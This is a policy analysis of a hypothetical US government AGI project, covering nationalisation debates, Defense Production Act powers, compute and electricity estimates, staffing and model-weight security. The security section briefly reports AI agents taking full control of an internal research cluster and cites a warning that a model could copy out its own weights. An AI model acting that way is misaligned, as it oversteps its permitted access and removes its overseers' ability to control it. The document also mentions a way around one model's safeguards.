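The idea has some support inside the industry. Sam Altman mused in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He did not claim to know whether it would happen, and the remark does not commit OpenAI to handing anything over.

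### The arguments over public ownership

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) argues that if the industry's own researchers believe AI might kill everyone, a few rich men should not be deciding whether to build it, least of all men he considers dishonest. He also objects to the industry's growing role in the security services and to a business plan that relies on eliminating office jobs. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, of whether the public or the owners have the final say.

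Ackerman's argument is strong against the claim that voluntary promises are enough. But Ackerman moves too quickly from the need for public control to the need for public ownership, since a licensing law might provide the control. Ackerman also doesn't explain why a president would be a safer owner. Ackerman distrusts the security services as well as the companies, and nationalisation would give complete command of the models to the president those services work for.

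Others want a smaller or later transfer. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would take 50 per cent of the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* shares his worry about concentrated power but rejects his solution. The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would nationalize the two companies only if investors lose faith in them. They argue that both companies began with public-spirited aims and then gave way to market incentives. Waiting for a collapse would make the purchase much cheaper, as it did when the government took most of General Motors in 2009, but the government would take control after the companies had lost staff and money. Anthropic's record share sale in November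 shows that investors have not rejected it yet.

Writing for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, Adam Thierer argues against every form of state ownership. He says that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will succeed, so a country does best when many firms try different ones, and that officials who own part of one firm will favour it. He also objects on political grounds, citing the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of regulating airlines. Kahn found that the regulators had become so protective of the existing airlines that the best remedy was to abolish the agency. Thierer adds that the Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open.

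His last argument, about speech, is that people increasingly get information from AI models, so a government that owned them could shape what the public reads. He would deal with the risks through taxes and general regulations.

Thierer's evidence is strongest on equity stakes, where pressure from politicians is already visible. It applies less well to a secret project with one military purpose, which would neither sell products nor communicate with the public. Competition in AI also carries a risk that it did not carry in air travel, because a company that rushes out a dangerous model can harm people who never bought it. Supporters of nationalisation will find his warning about political control the hardest to answer, since any safeguard would have to restrain the president who appoints the managers.

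### What the Defense Production Act allows

The DPA has a reputation as a law for seizing industry. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the armed forces' appeals court, disputed that reputation in CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from a research centre at Georgetown University. He described a collection of separate powers, some narrow and some broad, whose application to AI "can be substantial". Three parts of the law remain in force:

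- *Title I* lets the president put government orders first, require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities.
- *Title III* lets him pay for production through purchases, loans and guarantees. In October 2026 Trump used the DPA to put $150 million into petrol and diesel production, though experts told CBS News in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* that refineries had no spare capacity. Money for chips would meet the same difficulty if the factories were already full.
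- *Title VII* lets him demand information, as Biden did from AI developers. It also protects companies from antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that he has approved.

AI almost certainly falls within the scope of the Defense Production Act. The act's definition of national defence, quoted in NTU's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, covers energy, space and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as the armed forces. The dispute among lawyers is over how much the president may order under it.

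The government's power to put its orders first is the most settled. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, explains the two ratings an order can carry. A DO order goes ahead of ordinary orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both. Suppose a chip company can deliver 100,000 processors in a quarter, all already sold to cloud companies. If the Pentagon places a DO order for 30,000, the cloud companies get 70,000. If it then places a DX order for 80,000, the DO customer gets the remaining 20,000 and the cloud companies get none that quarter. A company that receives a rated order must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers for the parts it needs.

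A rating changes which customers get chips first but does not increase the supply, and it loses its value if too many customers have one. The review commission wanted DX ratings for items throughout the AI "ecosystem", which could have left one laboratory's top-priority order competing with another's.

The other two powers in Title I are largely untested. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Baker's finding that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when they rationed metals such as copper and aluminium. Federal agencies have claimed that they can make a company accept a contract for something it does not normally produce. Baker argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and did not. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorisation from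 Congress before an agency claims a vast power, supports his argument.

Most of the DPA is temporary and may soon lapse. The latest extension, in a stopgap funding law, expires on 11 December 2026, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. If Congress does not extend it again, the president will lose his Title I powers. The section on voluntary agreements is one of the few that do not expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. The government would therefore still have a legal basis for a consortium, but not for compelling anyone to join it.

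### Buying up the computing

A government could stop private companies from training frontier models without banning it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a government project might use the DPA to place priority orders for chips and cloud computing. Suppliers would fill these orders first, so private laboratories would remain privately owned but have too little computing power for a large training run. LawAI describes a variant in which officials allocate chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, so that an allocation works as a licence.

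The first steps are legally secure, since the government may buy chips and have its own orders filled first. Its authority is disputed when the purpose is to deprive others of chips. Before controlling the general distribution of a material, the president must find that it is scarce, that it is essential to defence, and that there is no less disruptive way to meet the need. Courts usually defer to such findings, but a judge might examine them more closely if the government left the chips in a warehouse. LawAI calls the licensing variant unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks it unlikely, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the idea is contested.

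It would also work slowly, because new orders would not affect the large numbers of chips that companies already have in their own data centres. To reach those chips, the president would have to allocate the "facilities" themselves, using the least tested words in the law.

The laboratories whose chip orders were displaced might get no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a customer with a valuable contract for some of that steel asked to be compensated. The Supreme Court refused, reasoning that the government had taken the steel and not the customer's contract. The laboratories would be in much the same position.

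### Secrecy and export law

Officials can classify information that the government owns, pays for or controls. If a company trains a model under a Pentagon contract, officials can use the contract to classify the model's weights and methods. They generally can't classify research that a company funds with its own money. The main exception is information about nuclear weapon design, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts no matter who produced it.

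Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take that law as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but conclude that Congress would have to grant the authority. They expect a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. An order not to publish is a "prior restraint", the kind of censorship that American courts are least willing to permit. They think the amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights.

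That division is inconvenient for a government trying to keep a lead. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that a laboratory's methods may be as valuable as its weights, and a court would be most likely to protect methods as speech. The courts never settled whether the government could block the publication of information about nuclear weapons either. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material.

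Export law reaches further into private work. LawAI explains that, under the Commerce Department's rules, an "export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen inside the United States. If the department put frontier weights on its control list, a laboratory might need licences for many of its own engineers. But the rules generally exempt software that anyone may download, so a company could escape them by publishing its weights, the outcome the government would least want.

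It is less clear that export law lets officials keep a model from American customers. The government restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, after hearing of a way around its safeguards. This was apparently the episode that took Anthropic's frontier models offline for 19 days. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, had alerted officials. It argues that cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision, and that nobody has yet established who has the authority to make it.

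### The steel case and the price of a takeover

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that soldiers needed the steel. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

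Lawyers still assess presidential power using the scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. A president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorization, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. This matters for AI because the original DPA let the president requisition property, and Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. A president who used today's DPA to seize an AI laboratory would be claiming a power that Congress once gave and then withdrew.

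The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, as long as the government pays fair compensation. But Congress wrote the law for factories and mines, and lawyers could argue for years over whether a trained model is one of the "articles or materials" it covers.

Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law to nationalise the companies, but the government would still have to pay for them. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts usually measure by market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Model weights that a company keeps secret very probably qualify.

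Ackerman's plan fails because the DPA, which he names as the legal means, gives the government no power to confiscate a company. Even an act of Congress could not allow the government to take one without paying for it. Ackerman himself mentions that France paid huge sums for its nationalisations in the 1980s.

The amount of compensation would be hard to determine. If the government copied the weights and left the originals, the company could still use its model but would have lost its secret. If shares fell because of talk of a takeover, judges would have to decide whether to use the earlier price. Requiring permits would probably cost the government far less, since courts seldom treat a limit on how owners use their property as a taking. The lower cost is another reason to expect soft nationalisation first.

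### If a company refuses

Suppose the Pentagon asks the company with the best model to train a new one for attacks on enemy networks, and the company declines. No general law obliges it to sell. The dispute could then go through the following steps:

1. The Pentagon issues a rated order under Title I. The company has about two weeks to accept or reject it in writing.
2. The company rejects the order. The regulations normally allow this when a supplier does not provide the item or service, and in some cases when it makes the item only for its own use. Its position is weaker if it already trains special versions of its models for the government.
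3. The Commerce Department directs the company to accept anyway. The government argues that the DPA covers "services", which include developing critical technology, and that training a model is such a service.
4. The company complies under protest and asks a judge for an emergency order to stop the work. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Rozenshtein cites, considers this the likeliest course, because wilful refusal is a crime. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A judge can sometimes rule within days.
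5. The court decides whether the order demands an existing product or a new one. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a fair case if it merely wants an existing model without the company's usage rules, since the law lets the president set conditions when he allocates services. He thinks a demand for retraining looks much more like a new product, and a model trained from scratch is further still from anything the company sells.
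6. The company adds a constitutional objection, that choosing how a model behaves is a form of expression and the government may not compel it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court gave some protection to the way platforms select content, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give. The Pentagon would have a stronger legal basis, because the DPA explicitly grants the power to compel, while the FBI relied on an old procedural law.

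The company would probably win against an order to train a new model, but would probably lose if the Pentagon wanted only priority access to an existing one. If the government lost, it could give the contract and priority for chips to a more willing company, or ask Congress for a clearer law. A president who sent officials to take over the data centre without authorisation from Congress would be repeating Truman's mistake when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

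Winning in court might not get the government a good model either. The order would bind the company, but engineers who disliked the task could resign, or do it slowly or badly in ways that no judge would detect. Rozenshtein points out that the government may not need to win, because a credible threat can be enough to make a company negotiate. Such a threat works best on a company with a lot of other federal business to lose.

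### The Genesis Mission

The closest existing government programme, the Genesis Mission, avoids these problems because participation is voluntary. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It aims to speed up scientific research, and the Energy Department wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Researchers would use the national laboratories' linked supercomputers, data and robotic equipment to train scientific models and run AI agents that propose and test hypotheses.

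The order provided no new money. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investments, about a three-hundredth of the annual spending that Chessen and Martell's comparison implies for a programme on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo. That month it also signed memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. These set out an intention to cooperate but do not oblige a company to hand over weights or chips.

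The Genesis Mission's structure is between ordinary contracts and a consortium. The companies own their general-purpose models and decide what to train next, while the department chooses the scientific problems and controls its laboratories. No participant is tasked with building AGI, and a model that could only predict how a new alloy behaves would still count as a success.

The Energy Department would still be a natural host for an AGI project. The government owns most of the department's national laboratories and contractors run them, and some have decades of experience keeping nuclear secrets. To turn the Genesis Mission into an AGI project, the president would have to give it that goal and a director with authority over the partners, and the companies would have to contribute their best model weights and methods. Congress would have to pay for computing on the scale of a frontier AI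 company, which the laboratories' scientific supercomputers were not designed to provide.

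## How much computing, electricity, money and staff a project would need

A government AGI project would need to secure computing first, because computing would cost more than everything else and would determine how much electricity and building work the project needed. Writing for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that by the end of 2027 a US project could carry out a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. They assumed that the government would pool the private sector's AI chips and spend as large a share of national output as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the moon landings. They did not recommend such a project or predict that it would happen.

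### From a budget to a training run

The calculation has three steps:

1. *Budget.* At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American output in a year, equal to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA's share peaked at about 0.8 per cent during the Apollo programme, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho take the higher figure and suppose that the government spends it every year for three years.
2. *Chips.* They assign 80 per cent of the money to hardware. In the first year a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) per second, and each year it buys 30 per cent more. The total is 0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second. That equals roughly 17 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.
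3. *Training run.* The chips work for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their top speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles their output. Multiplying these together gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 5,700 times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that GPT-4 needed.

The better-known figure of 27 million H100s comes from a second method, which starts from Nvidia's sales rather than a budget. Berg and Ho extended the trend in those sales, multiplied it by the American share of the world's AI computing, and assumed that chips lose their value over four years. They write that 27 million H100s could perform around 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. But the assumptions in their third step give only 1.9 × 10²⁹, which fits the 2 × 10²⁹ in their summary. That is about 9,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

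Berg and Ho's budget is generous by historical standards. They counted all $4.5 billion that NASA spent in 1966, of which Apollo received $3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts Apollo alone at 0.4 per cent of output in its peak year, the same as the Manhattan Project. A project that matched either programme's share of output would therefore have $122 billion a year and could afford a training run half as large. It might also cost far more than planned, since the Army's first estimate for the bomb was about $148 million and the final bill was $2.2 billion.

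The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Berg and Ho's value | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion | 0.6 × 10²⁹ operations | 2.4 × 10²⁹ operations |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 0.6 × 10²⁹ | 2.4 × 10²⁹ |
| Share of top speed achieved | 40 per cent | 0.6 × 10²⁹ | 2.4 × 10²⁹ |
| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | 30 per cent | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
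| Number of H100s to power | 27 million | 3.7 gigawatts | 14.8 gigawatts |
| Yearly gain in energy efficiency | 40 per cent | about 10 gigawatts | about 4 gigawatts |

None of these changes would make much difference to what the project could achieve. Epoch has used fourfold growth a year as the trend for the largest training runs, which means they double in size every six months. Halving the budget would therefore delay the project by six months, which is a lot if the American lead over China is also about six months but would hardly matter if AGI were ten years away.

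Bigger training runs also take time, however much money a project has. Developers normally work up to a new scale through a series of smaller runs, and Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than its makers expected. A project that tried to grow a thousandfold in two years would have to skip or rush some of those smaller runs.

### The electricity

Berg and Ho calculate that the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. They start from a server with eight H100s, which draws 10.2 kilowatts, add 10 per cent for cooling and other overheads, and assume that new chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year.

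The result is probably too low, because the calculation also multiplies by the 40 per cent utilisation. This assumes that a chip doing 40 per cent of its possible arithmetic draws only 40 per cent of its full power, but a chip that is waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity. Without the 40 per cent factor, the result is 18.5 gigawatts.

Measurements of existing chips also suggest that 7.4 gigawatts is too low. In January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that rate 27 million would need about 18 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, a rate at which 27 million would need about 30 gigawatts. Chips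 bought in 2027 will be more energy efficient, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts past improvement at 34 per cent a year, slightly slower than Berg and Ho assume. A range of 10 to 18 gigawatts seems more realistic.

No single site comes close to that. In September 2026 the largest AI data centre was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. By November Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch expects the five largest sites to have about 9.1 gigawatts of computing equipment in total by 2028. A personal blog, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reports that Meta plans to expand one of those five, Hyperion, to 7.5 gigawatts, with ten gas plants to supply it. Epoch expects only 1.6 gigawatts there by 2028, so most of the expansion is still only planned.

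### What a state would add to private spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected in October to make capital investments of $720–740 billion in 2026. That is about 2.4 per cent of American output, six times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak and three times NASA's at its peak. Some of the money goes to ordinary cloud services or to sites abroad, and the four companies are rivals spending it separately. Even so, they spent over $210 billion between July and September, more than the entire combined cost of the Manhattan Project and Apollo in today's prices.

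A government that added $244 billion a year would mostly bid against these companies for the same chips, which would raise the price. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left this effect out. The companies cannot always spend the money they have. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other firms delivered data-centre capacity late.

The state would contribute mainly by concentrating computing power that already exists. By May 2026 the world had AI computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100 chips, but OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Berg and Ho calculate that merging American resources would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power without any new chips, which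 would bring progress forward by about a year.

A government can also keep paying when investors will not. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that the big spenders' plans for 2026 total as much as $828 billion including SpaceX, which owns xAI, and that every one of the five except Microsoft spent more cash than it generated in the third quarter. On 30 October, Nasdaq 100 companies lost over $1 trillion in market value, partly because of fears about this spending. Public money adds little while investors are still willing to finance the next generation of data centres, but if they refused, the data centres would be built only if the government paid for them.

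### What money cannot speed up

Electricity takes the longest to obtain. Companies had 5,994 megawatts of data centres under construction in the main North American markets at the end of 2025, down from 6,350 a year earlier, although demand was rising. Quartz (2026) attributes the fall, the first since 2020, to delays over permits, zoning and power. Developers of the largest proposed campuses have responded by planning their own off-grid power plants, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026).

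Berg and Ho accept that a power plant of more than 3 gigawatts has usually taken about five years to build. They propose instead to use the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that companies already planned to install in 2027, or to take power from existing plants near a site such as Abilene, Texas. But much of the new gas capacity was meant for data centres, so the project would be taking it from the companies. Even all 8.8 gigawatts would be too little for a project that needed 10 to 18 gigawatts. The plan to use existing plants relies on a right to requisition property that the Defense Production Act no longer contains.

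The country as a whole has enough electricity. Eighteen gigawatts is less than 4 per cent of average American generation, and the hard part is delivering it all to one place. Berg and Ho deliberately studied this worst case, in which a single site needs all the power. A project could ease the problem by training one model across several sites, but the connections between them would add ways for a run to fail.

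Chips are the second constraint. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* explains that factories can make only so much high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together. Most of the chips are made and packaged in Taiwan, where companies do not have to obey American priority orders. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving the supply chain to the United States will take years and that foreign components could contain hidden means of sabotage. The project would therefore depend most on Taiwan during the crisis that made it seem urgent. Berg and Ho also cite a possible war over Taiwan as a reason their estimate may be too high.

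Good wages could probably attract enough builders, though vetting them all for a secret site would be a bigger problem than paying them. More than 5,000 people have worked on the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. At that ratio, a project of 10 to 18 gigawatts would need between 42,000 and 75,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers.

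### The researchers

A frontier project needs far fewer researchers than builders, but it can't train researchers quickly. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected a core team of "a few hundred researchers" at a secure location. Engineers to keep the chips working and staff to prepare data and test the model would probably bring the total to a few thousand.

Staff pay would be a small part of the budget. If the project employed 3,000 people at an average cost of $1 million each, it would spend $3 billion a year, just over 1 per cent of $244 billion. The obstacle is federal pay law, which caps the basic pay of most civil servants a little below $200,000. Leading AI researchers earn several times as much, and a few earn many millions. The government could avoid the cap by employing researchers through a contractor, as it does at most of its national laboratories. Aschenbrenner likewise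 expects something close to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. Agencies that want their own experts to supervise the contractor would still have to hire them on federal pay, and these agencies are already short of such experts.

The problem of security clearances would take longer to solve. Normally only American citizens can hold one, and investigating a candidate for top-secret access often takes six months or more. Many of the best researchers in the United States are foreigners. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers at American institutions, 38 per cent took their first degrees in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of those who studied abroad have since become Americans, and the sample was not drawn from the staff of the frontier companies. But the figures suggest that a project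 open only to citizens could lose a large share of its best candidates, some of whom might then go to work for a rival.

During the Manhattan Project, officials cleared foreign scientists and brought in a British team, so a determined government can make exceptions. It could also divide the work, giving people without clearances the problems that reveal least about the final model. That would slow research that depends on sharing results quickly.

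The shortage of researchers may ease. Staff at Anthropic already use models for much of their work, and if AI takes over more of it, a few hundred people might do what now takes thousands. Computing would then matter even more, and the government might be able to grant the whole team security clearances in time.

### Building new sites or taking over existing ones

The data centre at Abilene costs about $32 billion, including its chips, and takes around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI expected it to reach the equivalent of a million H100s in November 2026. At roughly that price, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would cost about $860 billion, compared with the $732 billion that Berg and Ho's project would spend in three years. Falling chip prices could close most of that gap, so their budget is more plausible than their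 power estimate.

A government in a hurry might finish building in less than two years. xAI was told that its first Colossus cluster would take two years but finished it in 122 days, and it planned to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). But xAI was building at only one or two sites. A project building that fast at ten or more would need transformers, turbines and specialists for all of them at the same time.

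Taking over existing data centres would be faster, but the government would have to take them from the companies that own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, so seizing either one would give the government a model, a staff and some leases on other companies' data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If that share has held, they have the equivalent of about 14 million H100s, roughly half of what Berg and Ho's project needs. At Abilene's price, those chips and their buildings would cost about $450 billion new, and the owners could demand market value as compensation.

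The government would also have to decide whose service to cut off, since banks, hospitals and federal agencies use the same data centres. It could limit the damage by taking only the chips that AI companies use for research. OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and serving customers in 2025. If the other leading laboratories do the same, together they use at most about 5 million H100s for research. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, these chips could complete a training run about 1,600 times the size of GPT-4's in 100 days, if engineers could spread the run across scattered sites.

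Renting data centres, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, would be cheapest, would require no seizure and could start within months. The main argument for building new ones is security. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* favours "purpose-built, fortress-like data centers" as the most direct protection for model weights. A government that wanted to move quickly would probably start in rented buildings and move into its own as it finished them, so its most valuable weights would be in the less secure buildings during the early years.

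### Whether a project could be secret

A project on Berg and Ho's scale could not hide its existence. Its yearly budget would equal about a quarter of American defence spending. Other traces would be just as large:

- *Chip orders.* The project would need more computing than all the world's AI chips provided in May 2026. The purchases would show up in Nvidia's accounts, and cloud companies would ask why their own orders were late.
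- *Electricity and heat.* Large data centres need rows of cooling equipment outdoors, which satellites can photograph. Epoch's staff combine such images with building permits, and their estimates of a site's power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. They have even sized a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports. China's intelligence services can presumably do at least as well in Texas.
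- *Hiring.* Several hundred well-known specialists would leave their jobs or stop appearing at conferences. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had vanished from the journals. This clue is weaker now, because frontier companies already publish little.

Splitting the project into small sites would make it only a little easier to hide. Data centres under 100 megawatts are harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, but a project that needed 10 gigawatts would require more than a hundred of them, each with its own power supply, builders and neighbours.

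It would be much easier to hide what a known building is used for. 404 Media quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because rental agreements are sometimes secret. A government could rent a site the size of Colossus 2, about a million H100s, without changing the site's appearance or electricity bill. In 100 days, that site could complete a training run more than 300 times the size of GPT-4's and about 14 times the size of the one that produced Grok 4 in 2025. A secret project of that size is feasible as long as nobody involved discloses it.

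*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post, lists common objections to secrecy, including leaks by employees, the energy needed and the difficulty of hiding anything from foreign intelligence services. The objection about energy is much weaker if the project works inside a commercial data centre. The objection about leaks remains, because even a project that fewer people know about needs engineers who understand what they are training.

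The Manhattan Project had more than 1,500 leaks. Its official historians wrote in 1944 that prompt action had kept spies from passing on any substantial information (Aftergood, 2014). They were wrong, because Soviet agents were already inside the project. Members of Congress knew much less than these agents did. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the Secretary of War discouraged members who asked about the project from visiting its sites, and that congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944 without knowing what it was building.

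## Whether a government project could be kept secure, safe and accountable

Like the Manhattan Project, a government AGI project could lose its secrets to a rival and escape the control of elected representatives. It would also need a way to stop a dangerous model in time, and it might frighten China into attacking it. The fair comparison on each point is with private companies developing AGI under today's rules or stricter ones.

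### Five levels of security

In its 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND argued that developers and policymakers needed a shared language for describing thieves and defences. The report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive helped to write it. At one extreme, RAND says, an attacker simply tricks the staff, and at the other an army takes over the site. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer can probably keep out:

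1. *SL1:* an amateur.
2. *SL2:* a professional hacker looking for an easy target.
3. *SL3:* a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee.
4. *SL4:* a routine operation by the hackers of a leading state.
5. *SL5:* the same hackers when their government has made this theft a top priority.

A state whose top priority is stealing a model's weights can recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and spend years on a single operation. The highest level of security therefore requires a developer to keep the weights on an isolated network and limit how fast data can leave it. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in 33 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. If the network can physically release only 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft takes more than seven months, which gives guards time to notice it.

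That limit would also allow only about 50 page-long answers a second, far too few for a company with millions of customers. A government project that used its model only for research could work within the limit. This is the best security argument for such a project, though a company could do the same with a model it had not yet put on sale.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing an AI model's weights. A company cannot read a foreign spy agency's messages, check job applicants against classified records or threaten another country with retaliation. But the government can do all these things for a company it does not own, as it already does for arms manufacturers.

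Companies do not publish their security level. In *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI research group's website, the speaker guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few had perhaps begun work on SL4. That would be an improvement on 2024, when Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* complained that they compared themselves with "random tech startups". They would still be at least one level short of stopping even a routine operation by a leading state. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force that is trying to turn SL5 into a standard companies could adopt, while the companies' own security teams try not to slow down research.

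OpenAI's experience in July suggests that the guess is not too harsh. Its own agents took full control of an internal research cluster without help from a foreign intelligence service. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model used internally could become an insider threat and copy its own weights out. A government project would have to guard against the same threat, and security clearances would not help.

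The government's own security record is mixed. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken records on more than 21 million people. The NSA lost some of its best hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish in 2016. The NSA's loss is the closest precedent for the theft of model weights, because the tools worked for anyone who had a copy, and foreign hackers soon reused them. *America's Superintelligence Project*, based on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, concludes that the country has to fix the weaknesses in AI security whether or not it launches a national project.

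### Whether China already has the weights

If China can already steal the models it wants from American companies, the case for putting the best models under government control is much stronger. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said after the November elections that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing model weights and had fuller access to frontier models than the US government did. He gave no evidence for this.

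Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September, was more definite. He said he was 90 per cent sure that both companies employed Chinese spies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. His experience gives some weight to his view of how loosely the companies vet their staff, but he named no spy and described no theft. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*.

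The public court cases do not settle the matter. In January a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. The stolen material was documents, not a frontier model's weights. Prosecutors have not publicly tied the OpenAI employee arrested over a hidden recorder to any state.

At the end of September, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked five leading developers for data on every known attempt to gain illegal access to their model weights. The Reuters reporter who saw his letters noted that there were few known cases of stolen weights (Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). Khanna's party takes over the House in January, so he may soon be able to subpoena the data.

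Official documents deal mostly with distillation, which means copying a model through its answers. The September advisory from the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency called distillation the "critical core" of some Chinese companies' work, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation as an attack on China's development. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

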